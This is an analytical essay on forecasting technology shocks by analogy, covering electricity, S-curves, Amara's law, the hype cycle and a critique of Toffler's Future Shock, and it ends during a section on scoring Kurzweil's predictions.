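# Predicting technology shocks from earlier ones: Future Shock, the internet, cloud computing, mobile phones and AI

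## How an earlier technology is used to predict a later one

Forecasters often predict what a new technology will do by comparing it with an older one whose history they know. They most often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with the internet or electricity. The choice matters because the two took different lengths of time to change the economy and ruined different investors.

Huxiu's *电气化历史揭示AI技术革命或经历两阶段泡沫与破灭* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site whose title means roughly that AI may repeat the two bubbles of electrification, compares AI with three earlier technologies. If AI follows the internet, infrastructure and applications will grow at almost the same time. If it follows the railways, the builders of infrastructure will go bust first and the applications will pay off years later. The essay favours the comparison with electricity, where the power companies crashed, factories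 and homes slowly went on adopting electricity, and a larger boom in applications followed. Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but by 1901 electric lighting had reached only 6% penetration in the United States. Judging by that history, the real change from AI could be several years to several decades away.

The comparison with electricity suggests that AI's effects on jobs will take a long time to appear, because firms must first reorganise. Rosalsky (2026), in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, instead draws on research into earlier recessions, which suggests that downturns can speed up automation. A crash in AI investment might therefore bring job losses forward. Such a crash would not be evidence against the technology itself. The economist Jared Bernstein, in a conversation published as Krugman's *bubbel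 trubbel* (2026), called AI "probably a bubble" but also expected it to raise productivity (output per hour worked) significantly.

The prediction depends largely on which facts about the earlier technology the forecaster includes. The Huxiu essay treats the internet bubble as a bubble in applications only, although telecom companies also overbuilt their networks and crashed. When they are included, the internet looks somewhat more like the railways.

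### What makes an analogy hold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an argument by analogy as one that starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. To make a prediction about a new technology, a forecaster picks an earlier one, such as electricity, and identifies the features they share: both serve nearly every industry, need expensive facilities and keep improving. Productivity rose late with electricity, so the forecaster infers that it will also rise late with the new technology.

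An argument of that form does not guarantee Q. A green hat resembles a green truck in color, to use an example from the law review article *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, but that is no reason to think the hat needs an engine. Any two things are alike in some respects, so listing more similarities does not help much. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha's remedy is to ask how the properties depend on one another. Even then, Bartha thinks an analogy can make a conclusion plausible but can hardly ever give it substantial support.

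An earlier technology supports a forecast about a later one only if the features they share caused the earlier outcome. The Huxiu essay offers two causes for the slow start of electricity. Electric light needed a new and costly network of wires, while gas lamps were cheap and already there. Firms also had to reorganise their work before electricity made them more productive. If the wires caused the delay, the analogy fails for AI, since most firms can already reach it over the internet. If reorganisation caused it, the analogy may well hold. Both explanations fit the same dates, so choosing between them would require looking at other cases, such as technologies that needed a lot of reorganisation but no new network, to see whether they were slow too.

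Carroll and Sørensen (2024) note that business strategists rely widely on analogy, although many logicians rate it a weak form of argument. They respond by looking for ways to build better arguments with it, which seems right. An analogy makes it easy to find a possible cause but is a poor way to confirm it.

### Capability, adoption and consequence

Someone might predict that by 2035 AI will do the bookkeeping of small firms and bookkeepers will be out of work. That prediction contains three forecasts, which need to be checked separately.

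A *capability forecast* is about what a technology will be able to do, for example that by 2035 a program will be able to keep a small firm's accounts with no more errors than a trained bookkeeper makes. An *adoption forecast* is about how many people or firms will use the technology and by when, for example that half of all small firms will use the program by 2035. A *consequence forecast* is about what that use will do to jobs, firms, politics or daily life, for example that half of today's bookkeeping jobs will be gone. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is remembered mainly for a consequence forecast, that accelerating change would overwhelm people.

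Any of the three predictions can come true without the others. The program might work perfectly by 2030 while firms keep their bookkeepers because a bank wants a human signature. Every firm might adopt it but keep the same staff and have them chase late payments instead. Or the jobs might go because a government simplified its tax code, in which case the forecaster would be right about the consequence only by luck. An earlier technology also helps with some of these predictions more than others. The history of electricity may help predict how fast firms will reorganise, but it doesn't help predict whether a program will get the sums right.

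### Reference classes, base rates and S-curves

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one, and a *base rate* is how often some outcome occurred within it. A single analogy is a reference class with one member, so its base rate can only be 0% or 100%. A larger class gives a more useful rate, but the forecaster still has to choose which cases to include. Suppose that 5 of 20 earlier household gadgets ended up in most homes, a base rate of 25%. Suppose that 6 of those 20 had reached a tenth of homes within three years, and 4 of the 6 went on to reach most homes. For a new gadget that also reached a tenth of homes within three years, the forecaster could use this smaller class, which has a base rate of 67%. Both rates are correct, and arithmetic can't determine which one the forecaster should use.

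People can instead choose an earlier technology because it supports the conclusion they want. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze complains that people facing uncertainty turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending. The nuclear arms race, for example, is a popular comparison, and the powers survived it. Whether AI is too different from anything earlier for such comparisons is a separate dispute, but the warning applies to any set of cases chosen to fit a conclusion already reached.

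Forecasters also use past cases to estimate the shape of a new technology's growth. Adoption often follows an *S-curve*, in which it starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off near a limit. In the standard version, growth per year equals r × p × (1 − p/K), where p is the share of people using the technology, K is the limit and r is the early growth rate. While p is small beside K, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is about r × p. This is exponential growth, with a constant *doubling time* (the time a growing quantity takes to double) of about 0.69/r. As p approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

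In the table, three technologies start at 1% of households. One doubles every year without limit. The other two follow S-curves with the same early growth rate, but one levels off at 100% of households and the other at 30%.

| Year | Steady doubling | S-curve, limit 100% | S-curve, limit 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
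| 4 | 16.0% | 13.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 24.4% | 15.7% |
| 6 | 64.0% | 39.3% | 20.6% |
| 7 | 128.0% | 56.4% | 24.5% |

In year 2, all three curves are within half a percentage point of each other, a difference too small for an ordinary household survey to detect. By year 7, steady doubling would put the product in 128% of homes, which is impossible, and the two S-curves differ by more than a factor of two. So a forecaster with early data can estimate r fairly well but K hardly at all. Adoption at least has an upper limit, because it can't exceed the whole population. A capability may have no obvious limit, and then an exponential and an S-curve fit the early data equally well.

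### Amara's law

According to Amara's law, the best-known rule of thumb for correcting technology forecasts, people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who called much the same thought "a modern maxim" in 1965. Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it is unclear when Amara first said it, though colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. Bill Gates put a version into the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotation site WIST (2023).

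Amara's Law says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein attributes the short-run overestimate to friction. A product that works in the laboratory still has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and settled habits. For example, VideaHealth built software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists bought it for the coloured overlays they could show to patients, who kept leaving with a diagnosis and no treatment, rather than for its accuracy. Greenstein attributes the long-run underestimate to accumulation. MP3 compression made it easy to send music over networks, but there were no licences or payment systems for doing so, and the first result was Napster and a decade of lawsuits. Over the next twenty years firms added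 licensing, phones and subscriptions, which together produced a streaming industry that nobody had designed.

This is a persuasive explanation of why forecasts of adoption run early, but the law is weaker as a forecasting rule than it looks. It doesn't define how long the short run lasts, so a believer can explain away any disappointment as short-run and keep waiting. Licklider's version, which compares one year with five or ten, and Gates's, which compares two years with ten, can at least be proved wrong. Greenstein's examples are also technologies that succeeded. A technology that failed had no large long-run effect to underestimate, and its early enthusiasts were wrong about the long run too. To apply the second half of the law, a forecaster must already know that the technology will succeed, which is what the forecast was supposed to determine.

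### The hype cycle and its tests

Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology, offers a more detailed version of the same pattern. In its hype cycle, a breakthrough attracts publicity and expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment". They then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream use begins. Gartner says the cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies "fall off along the way".

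The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle curve in 1995. The blogger David Gerard traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, which included a graph of publicity for an innovation peaking well before the innovation became useful to a computing department. Fosdick's graph was not based on measurements. He wanted to help managers tell which technologies had a future, and he did not assume that all of them would recover. Gerard complains that the later curve dropped this distinction, and that promoters of failing products like it because it shows a trough before every success, which lets them present failure as a good sign.

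People have also applied the hype cycle to AI. In *The AI hype is ending* (August 2024), Kovanovic placed generative AI (systems that produce text or images) past the peak, and Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* does the same. In November 2026 Krugman was still asking what to make of "this huge, huge investment in a very new technology". Investment is not quite the same thing as expectations, but investors do not usually spend this heavily in the trough that follows the peak.

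Several researchers have checked whether technologies follow the hype cycle curve. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared the results with counts of news articles and web searches, and they strongly criticized the method. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found mismatches with its reports.

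In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany went through twenty years of the published charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a networking blog's summary, reports that nobody noticed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream, and that many others died. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the 2006 chart already on the slope of enlightenment, apparently without ever having had a peak. Mullany suspects that the cycle feels true because people remember old predictions as better than they were, and remember the technologies that survived.

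The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many others became common without these swings. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered, a base rate that makes the trough a mildly bad sign.

Mullany and The Economist relied largely on Gartner's own placements, which are analysts' opinions about where expectations stand, so they tested the charts more than the underlying psychology. Steinert and Leifer used independent measures, but for only three technologies. Waves of excitement may still be real and common, but the tests undermine the inference people want to draw from the curve, that a technology now out of favor is due for a recovery.

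### Structured analogies and famous failures

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether forecasters do better when they use past cases more carefully. They had experts list past situations similar to the new one, rate how similar each was, and match its outcome to one of the new situation's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the expert, then derived the forecast from these answers, which left the expert less room to interpret the cases to fit a conclusion they already favoured.

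In the tests, experts predicted decisions made in eight conflicts. Those who didn't use structured analogies were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who did were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not improve accuracy.

The structure helped, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% is hard to attribute to the method, since experience was not randomly assigned and people who know a field well might have forecast better by any method. A conflict with a short list of possible decisions is also much easier to predict than the effect of a technology on an economy over thirty years. For technology forecasts, I would keep the advice to write down several cases before looking at the outcomes they suggest, but not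 the percentages.

The method can also fail because of a poor choice of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to global warming, asking for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found the approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". A search for past alarms produces a different set of cases from a search for past findings in atmospheric physics, so the wording of the request strongly influences the forecast.

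Lists of famous wrong predictions are an extreme case of the same fault. *Calibrated Forecasts* reproduces a typical one, which includes a New York Times editorial claiming that the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard did not understand basic physics, and Steve Jobs's recollection of how Atari and Hewlett-Packard turned down the personal computer. The compilers picked each entry because it was wrong, so such lists are not evidence that experts cannot predict technology or that sceptics always lose, although people cite them as if they were. A compiler could produce the same list whether experts got 50 or 950 of 1,000 predictions wrong. The lists also over-represent sceptics' mistakes, because a sceptic who dismissed the computer makes a better anecdote than an enthusiast whose invention nobody bought.

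Measuring an error rate requires predictions collected before anyone knew how they would turn out. MIT Technology Review has named ten breakthrough technologies a year for 25 years, about 250 in total, and MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* notes that some changed the world while others failed. Counting the successes and failures would give a base rate, but only for the kind of technology that the magazine's editors like.

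## Future Shock and the claim that change was accelerating

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) contains dozens of forecasts about life in rich countries. Because they come from one book, a reader can check the correct ones along with the wrong ones, which a list of famous failures would leave out. Nearly all of them rest on the claim that change was speeding up and that people could cope with only so much of it.

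### From a magazine article to a book

In a 1994 interview excerpted on the blog Afflictor, Toffler traced the idea to his time as a Washington reporter covering Congress. The birth control pill, near-universal television and passenger jets had all arrived within about five years, yet politicians spent almost all their time running systems that earlier generations had set up. In 1965 he published an article in the magazine *Horizon*, "The Future as a Way of Life", about a condition he called future shock. He thought that people whose own country changed fast enough could suffer the same culture shock as travellers arriving in a strange one. He may not have coined the phrase. The critic Ted Gioia points out that Neil Postman and Charles Weingartner had used it in a talk to educators in 1963 (*In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*).

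Toffler spent the next five years visiting universities, laboratories and government agencies and interviewing hundreds of people, from Nobel prizewinners to hippies. His claim became stronger during this time. In a passage of the article that appears in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), he asks readers to imagine a whole society, including its "most traditional members", suddenly moved into a new world. *Future Shock* has almost the same sentence, but with "traditional" changed to "irrational". By then, he was calling the condition "a real sickness" from which growing numbers of people already suffered.

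Alvin Toffler and his wife Heidi worked on the book together, though only his name was on the cover. Heidi did much of the research and editing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She saw the world to come* (2019). A New York Times obituary, reprinted as Pulse Uganda's *Heidi Toffler, Unsung Force Behind Futurist Books, Dies at 89*, also credits her with helping to conceive the central thesis. Alvin wrote in the acknowledgments that it was largely her book. She did not take a cover credit until 1993, and said she changed her mind partly because men kept congratulating her on having such a generous husband.

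### Technology, acceleration and the adaptive range

Toffler's argument starts with the idea that new technology leads to more technology. Someone has an idea, someone else puts it to practical use, and the product spreads and gives other people new ideas, which restart the cycle. Inventors can also combine each new machine with existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of machines. Ten machines allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and eleven allow 2,036. Most of these combinations are useless, so the count is a poor guide to how many inventions will follow.

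Toffler also gave figures for the speed of the cycle. Frank Lynn had studied twenty major innovations and found that the average time from scientific discovery to useful product had fallen by more than 60% since the start of the century. Robert Young, at the Stanford Research Institute, measured how long electrical appliances took to get from first sale to peak production. The average fell from 34 years for a group introduced before 1920, which included the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, to eight years for a group introduced between 1939 and 1959, which included television.

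Young's comparison probably exaggerates the change. A study done before 1970 could not have counted an appliance that went on sale in 1955 and peaked in 1990 as slow, because the peak hadn't happened yet. Early appliances also spread more slowly because homes were still getting electricity, which didn't hold back television. Some of the speed-up may well be real, but the drop from 34 years to eight is not a fair measure of it.

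Toffler argued that faster innovation means people change jobs, homes and friends more often, and that more of what they meet is new to them. He explained the strain with the example of a commuter. Catching the 8:05 train every morning takes hardly any thought, whereas taking a new job or buying a house does require thought. Rapid change turns many easy decisions back into hard ones, since a person who has just moved must work out even the train times, and it leaves less time for each decision. This seems to me the best reasoning in the book, and it does not depend on any of the medical claims that follow.

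Toffler took the last step of his argument from psychology. D. E. Berlyne of the University of Toronto held that the nervous system works best at a certain rate of stimulation. Toffler called the zone between too little and too much the *adaptive range*. Below it people get bored and perform badly, and above it they suffer future shock, becoming confused and irritable and then ill or apathetic.

Toffler did not say where the upper limit of a person's range lies or what unit to measure it in. This makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who copes can be said to have been inside their range and anyone who collapses outside it.

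### The evidence that change makes people ill

The most direct evidence came from Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe at the University of Washington School of Medicine. They asked thousands of people in the United States and Japan how much adjustment various events required, and turned the answers into points. The death of a husband or wife scored 100, moving house 20 and a holiday 13. Someone who went through all three in one year would have a life-change score of 133. The scale gave points to welcome and unwelcome events alike, which suited Toffler's claim that change itself caused harm.

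Rahe then tested the scale with Ransom Arthur, who headed a US Navy medical research unit. They gave a questionnaire to about 3,000 men on three cruisers about to spend six months at sea. Near the end of the voyage, research teams went through the ships' medical records. The 10 percent of men who had been through the most change in the previous year had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent who had been through the least.

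The design was sensible because the researchers collected the scores before the illnesses happened, and the men shared much the same food, work and doctors at sea. But the comparison leaves out the 80% of men with scores in between, so it does not show how well the score predicted illness for an ordinary sailor. The questionnaire also asked about changes in eating and sleeping, and a man may sleep badly because he is already getting ill.

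Later researchers found a weaker link between life changes and illness than Toffler's account suggests. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening, reviewing the field in *Science* in 1976, reported that correlations between life-change scores and illness were typically below 0.3, so the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in illness. In 1975, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer had found that unwelcome events were associated with distress, while welcome ones mostly were not. This is a problem for Toffler's account, because if change itself wore people down, welcome changes such as weddings and promotions should do so too.

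Toffler's other evidence has a similar problem. Lennart Levi, in Stockholm, showed films to office workers and measured their stress hormones. The levels fell during a bland travel film and rose during both a war film and the comedy *Charley's Aunt*. Toffler concluded that any strong stimulation, pleasant or not, strains the body. The experiment shows that laughter and anger can raise the same hormones, but not that watching many comedies would make people ill.

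The most vivid cases in Future Shock are a soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire and a girl in Waco, Texas, who calmly bought a record while a tornado was wrecking the shop. Both were in mortal danger, which is enough to explain strange behaviour without a theory about novelty. Toffler also cites a study of 4,486 widowers whose death rate rose by about 40% in the first six months after their wives died. He suggests that the many adjustments they had to make may have done more harm than the grief, but the figures can't separate the two effects.

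Even if Holmes and Rahe were right about individuals, Toffler would still need to show that life-change scores were rising across society, and he offers no such measurement. The scores may have been falling, even as households acquired new appliances and more television channels. Bereavement has some of the highest scores on the scale, and far more families lost a child or a young parent in 1900 than in 1970.

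### The trends Toffler extended

Toffler's case for acceleration rests on several series of numbers, and three of them are easy to check.

Toffler reported that production in 21 rich countries had grown by 4.5% to 5% a year between 1960 and 1968, a rate that doubles output about every fifteen years. He added that the doubling times were shrinking, and that output would double perhaps five times over a seventy-year life, making it 32 times as large. Five doublings in seventy years is one every fourteen years. If output doubled every fifteen years instead, it would grow about 25-fold, so the figure of 32 already includes some acceleration.

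The years from 1970 to 2025 make a fairer test, since Toffler could not have known them:

55 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.67 doublings, and 2^3.67 ≈ 12.7

Output should therefore have grown almost thirteenfold even with no further acceleration. Real GDP in the United States rose about four and a half times, doubling roughly every 25 years, and the large economies of western Europe grew more slowly. Doubling times got longer, in large part because productivity growth slowed from around 1973.

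Toffler's figures for France suggest why he expected change to accelerate. French industrial production rose 5% between 1910 and 1939, then about 220% between 1948 and 1965. But the first period includes a world war and the Depression, and the second starts while the country was rebuilding after another war, so some of what he took for acceleration was recovery.

*Future Shock* cited an estimate that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5% a year and would double in eleven years. About 1.35 billion people lived in cities in 1970. If that number had doubled every eleven years, everyone would have lived in cities by the early 1990s. It actually took until the late 1990s to double once.

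A better series on the same page of the book is evidence against acceleration. The world had four cities of a million people in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. The number doubled on average every 22 years in the first period and every 21 years in the second, so the growth rate hardly changed in a century. Exponential growth produces larger and larger additions even at a constant rate, but Toffler often treats large additions as proof that the rate itself is rising.

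Toffler's speed series runs from camel caravans at 8 miles per hour, through a steam train at 100 in the 1880s and an aeroplane at 400 in 1938, to space capsules at 18,000 in the 1960s. The futurist Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), objects that this does not compare like with like. Camel caravans carried ordinary travellers and goods, whereas space capsules carried a few astronauts. Airline passengers today travel at about 500 miles per hour, only a quarter faster than the fastest pilots of 1938. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976, but the airlines retired it in 2003.

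Curry thinks Toffler throughout mistook the middle of an S-curve, where growth is fastest, for a permanent condition. Toffler also moved between timescales, using 300 years of history to show that change was enormous and the postwar boom to show that it was accelerating. As the first section's table of S-curves shows, a forecaster in 1970 could not easily have known when growth would slow, but Toffler might have asked whether it would.

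### What happened to the specific predictions

Toffler told his readers to put a silent "probably" before every "will" and not to take his dates too literally, so the table shows two scores for each forecast. The strict score counts a forecast as right only if it came true as written and on time, while the lenient score gives credit for getting the direction right.

| Forecast in *Future Shock* | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
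|---|---|---|---|
| People start moving into the sea well before 2000, and may later build cities there | Divers and researchers made short stays; nobody settled | Wrong | Wrong |
| Farming the sea becomes an industry to set beside agriculture | Fish farming now supplies a large share of the fish people eat | Right | Right |
| "Ad-hocracy", made up of temporary teams, replaces bureaucracy | Project teams spread inside organisations that kept their hierarchies | Wrong | Right |
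| People throw away or rent more of what they use | Disposable packaging and rental services spread; paper clothing did not | Partly right | Right |
| Traditional families give way to looser and more varied ones | People marry later and live in more kinds of household, but US divorce rates fell after about 1980 | Partly right | Right |
| Information overload damages people's ability to think and decide | The volume of information grew enormously; the general breakdown did not come | Unproven | Partly right |

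According to the Los Angeles Times, the Tofflers believed that the economy would never again have a downturn. The United States was already in a recession when *Future Shock* came out in July 1970.

The ocean forecast failed because Toffler inferred what people would want from what engineers could do. A General Electric scientist, Walter Robb, had kept a hamster alive under water in a box made of a membrane that drew air from the water around it. Toffler imagined the same membrane in the walls of undersea hotels and apartment blocks. He did not ask who would pay to live in one when land on the shore was cheaper. His main source was the head of a marine laboratory, who expected people to occupy the sea within fifty years. Toffler said, correctly, that listening to the people building the future made it easier to believe in, and that is a reason to consult people who are not building it.

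Toffler did better with "ad-hocracy", his idea that companies were starting to form teams for single jobs and then disband them. Lockheed, for example, had created an organisation of 11,000 people to build 58 military transport planes and planned to need it for only five years. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, calls the idea "quite prescient" (Hines (2014), in *Future Shock revisited*). But Toffler also wrote that the new form would eventually replace bureaucracy, and he quoted an estimate that 65% of American workers would be in "non-routine" organisations by 2001. To show how fast government was reorganising, he pointed to two new cabinet departments, Housing and Urban Development (1965) and Transportation (1967), which both still exist. He also mentioned a merger of Labor and Commerce, which never happened.

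Hines judges that far more of the book was on target than off, counting cloning, virtual reality and the excess of choice as successes and talking with dolphins as a failure. This impression is reasonable, but Hines did not list every forecast, and any score depends heavily on how generous the marker is. The blogger Dan Luu later tackled this problem for a whole group of futurists. In the table, lenient scoring counts several doubtful forecasts as successes, and most of these are only predictions that something already under way in 1970 would continue.

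### Had daily life changed more before 1930?

The earliest serious objection came within about a year, in a short 1971 note on *Future Shock* by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. He distinguished the pace of technology from the pace of change in how people live. For example, a nuclear power station is a great technical advance, but someone switching on a light can't tell whether the electricity came from uranium or coal.

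McCarthy argued that by that measure the period of rapid change was already over. Between 1890 and 1930 masses of people got electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio. A middle-class family could manage without servants and move to the suburbs, and young couples could drive away from their parents. Television only strengthened what radio had begun, and mass air travel changed society less than the railways had. He granted that people had been under stress for about five years, but he blamed social and political upheaval. He thought blaming technology would lead people to slow it down when they ought to be adapting to the social changes.

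Not all of McCarthy's examples hold up. He dismissed the contraceptive pill because he thought middle-class women already had adequate methods, but the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz later found that it helped many young American women enter long professional careers. His general point has held up better. Curry cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argued in 2016 that the inventions of the early twentieth century transformed life more than computers did.

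McCarthy himself forecast that rapid change in living patterns would resume within five to ten years, which was too early. Personal computers reached ordinary buyers in the late 1970s, but few households lived very differently because of them until the internet spread in the 1990s.

### Why people barely notice the future

Venkatesh Rao, writing on the blog Ribbonfarm in 2012, disputed Toffler's assumption that people experience technological change more or less directly. He argued that they almost never do, because designers and companies work hard to make new things feel like old ones. He called the result "manufactured normalcy". An airliner flies at 500 miles per hour and can make alarming manoeuvres, but pilots keep its turns and climbs so gentle that passengers feel little that they would not feel on a boat. Likewise, manufacturers present a handheld computer as a telephone, and the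 web reached people as a set of pages.

Rao added that products tend to fail when they ask people to change their habits abruptly, so the products that survive are ones people can absorb. If so, the adaptive range limits what companies can sell, and customers limit the speed of change by refusing to buy what they can't cope with. Rao therefore thought acceleration was the wrong worry. He was more concerned that the familiar metaphors might stretch until they suddenly stopped working and left people unable to understand the systems around them.

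Rao offers examples but no measurements, and his assurance that readers will not feel any big change in their own lives is hard to disprove. The mechanism also works only where people have a choice. A typesetter whose employer installs a computer has no say in how gently it is introduced. Rao himself gives another exception, cheap and abundant food, which reached everyone before most people knew how to handle it.

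In 2023, Gioia went further and said that the exact opposite of future shock had happened. He describes people as numb and unable to put their devices down, rather than reeling from them. He also says that films and songs hardly change, and notes that Harrison Ford, at 80, was still promoting sequels to films he had made decades earlier. Gioia sees people watching very short videos that software has picked for being like the last ones, rather than facing information overload. He does concede to Toffler that people are getting sick, and mentions rising depression and suicide.

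Gioia also complains that Toffler ignored social upheaval in favour of machines. That may be true of the 1965 article, but the book has chapters on families, subcultures and ways of living. The book also covers numbness. Toffler described apathy as the last stage of future shock, illustrated it with the story of the sleeping soldier, and thought that young Americans living in caves on Crete had reached it. On his theory, the blank-faced passenger with a phone could also be suffering from future shock.

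This answers Gioia but seriously weakens Toffler's argument. If agitation and apathy are both symptoms, along with nostalgia, drug use and enthusiasm for astrology, almost any behaviour confirms the diagnosis. Future Shock also treats denying that change is a problem as a symptom, so even a sceptic's disagreement counts as evidence for the diagnosis.

### Useful without being right

Toffler anticipated criticism in his introduction. "Theories do not have to be 'right' to be enormously useful," he wrote, and compared himself to medieval mapmakers. Explorers needed their maps to find the New World even though the maps were full of errors, and correcting those errors led to better maps.

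The comparison with mapmaking works for part of the book. The forecasts about output, cities and the sea were definite enough for later readers to correct, as a sailor can correct a map that puts an island in a definite place. Future Shock gives no limit for the adaptive range, so readers can't correct that idea in the same way. It is also hard to use the comparison to excuse errors in a book that tells millions of readers they may have a disease.

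I think a more modest version of Toffler's diagnosis survives. He was surely right that the speed of a change matters separately from where it leads. If a trade disappears over forty years, most of its workers retire from it and their children choose something else, but if it disappears over four, the same workers lose their jobs in middle age, and some will lose homes and marriages soon afterwards. Later research on life events supports concern about the faster loss, since it found harm where unwelcome changes accumulate.

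This version can be true even if not all of society is accelerating and people are, as Hines believes, more adaptable than Toffler expected. It depends on how fast one change reaches one group, and whether training, savings and public support can keep up, all of which researchers can measure. It also helps explain Toffler's remedies, which critics mostly forget. He proposed assemblies of ordinary citizens, serving for short periods like jurors, to discuss what kind of future they wanted. Ireland and several other countries have since held similar citizens' assemblies, though usually about particular laws.

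### The same question about AI

Anderson and Rainie (2026), of Elon University, asked a group of experts how well people would cope once AI plays a significantly larger part in daily life and in decisions that affect them, a question very close to Toffler's. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, published in April 2026, reports the answers they collected between December 2025 and February 2026. Of the experts who replied, 82% expected AI to reach that level of influence within ten years. About half said people would be somewhat to very resilient at that point, while 45% said they would be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient.

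Many respondents added that most people would accept AI's influence and feel no need to be resilient. That is closer to the numbness Gioia describes than to the collapse Toffler describes. It also makes the 45% harder to interpret, because someone who expects people to give in without a struggle might reasonably have chosen either answer.

The percentages describe only the people who replied. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 experts, chosen without random sampling, and 386 answered at least one question. Those who worry about human resilience were probably more willing than others to write about it. Toffler also consulted hundreds of well-informed people in the late 1960s and became convinced that a mass breakdown was near. The respondents may know much more about AI than the people Toffler consulted knew about the sea, but expertise in a technology gives little help in judging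 how much strain people can bear.

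## What happens when futurists' predictions are scored

Toffler was one of many futurists who published long lists of predictions, and several people have since scored such lists by marking each prediction right or wrong. Their results vary widely, and for the inventor Ray Kurzweil alone they range from 7% to 86% right. Much of that gap comes from differences in the scoring rules, so a score means little unless the reader knows the rules used.

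### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts from industry and universities rate every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still happen, a 4 a plain mistake, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

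The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. They disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 "very likely" innovations. That may have been a loose remark, but Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered each item on the main list more likely than that, they should have expected at least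 83 of the 100 to come true. Only about 45 did. Even if they meant something weaker by "very likely", they were much too confident.

It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same 100 items, so there is no way to tell how many of the successes any well-informed person would have predicted.

### Kurzweil's score, from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technology improves exponentially in power and price, and that when one technology levels off at the top of its S-curve, another continues the growth.

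In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, but the "essentially correct" group included predictions that he still expected to come true within a few years. Hines was also generous in marking his own forecasts from the 1990s. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rated 66% of them correct and another 22% essentially correct.

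Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and the results were much worse. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These were about virtual reality or lifelike long-distance presence.

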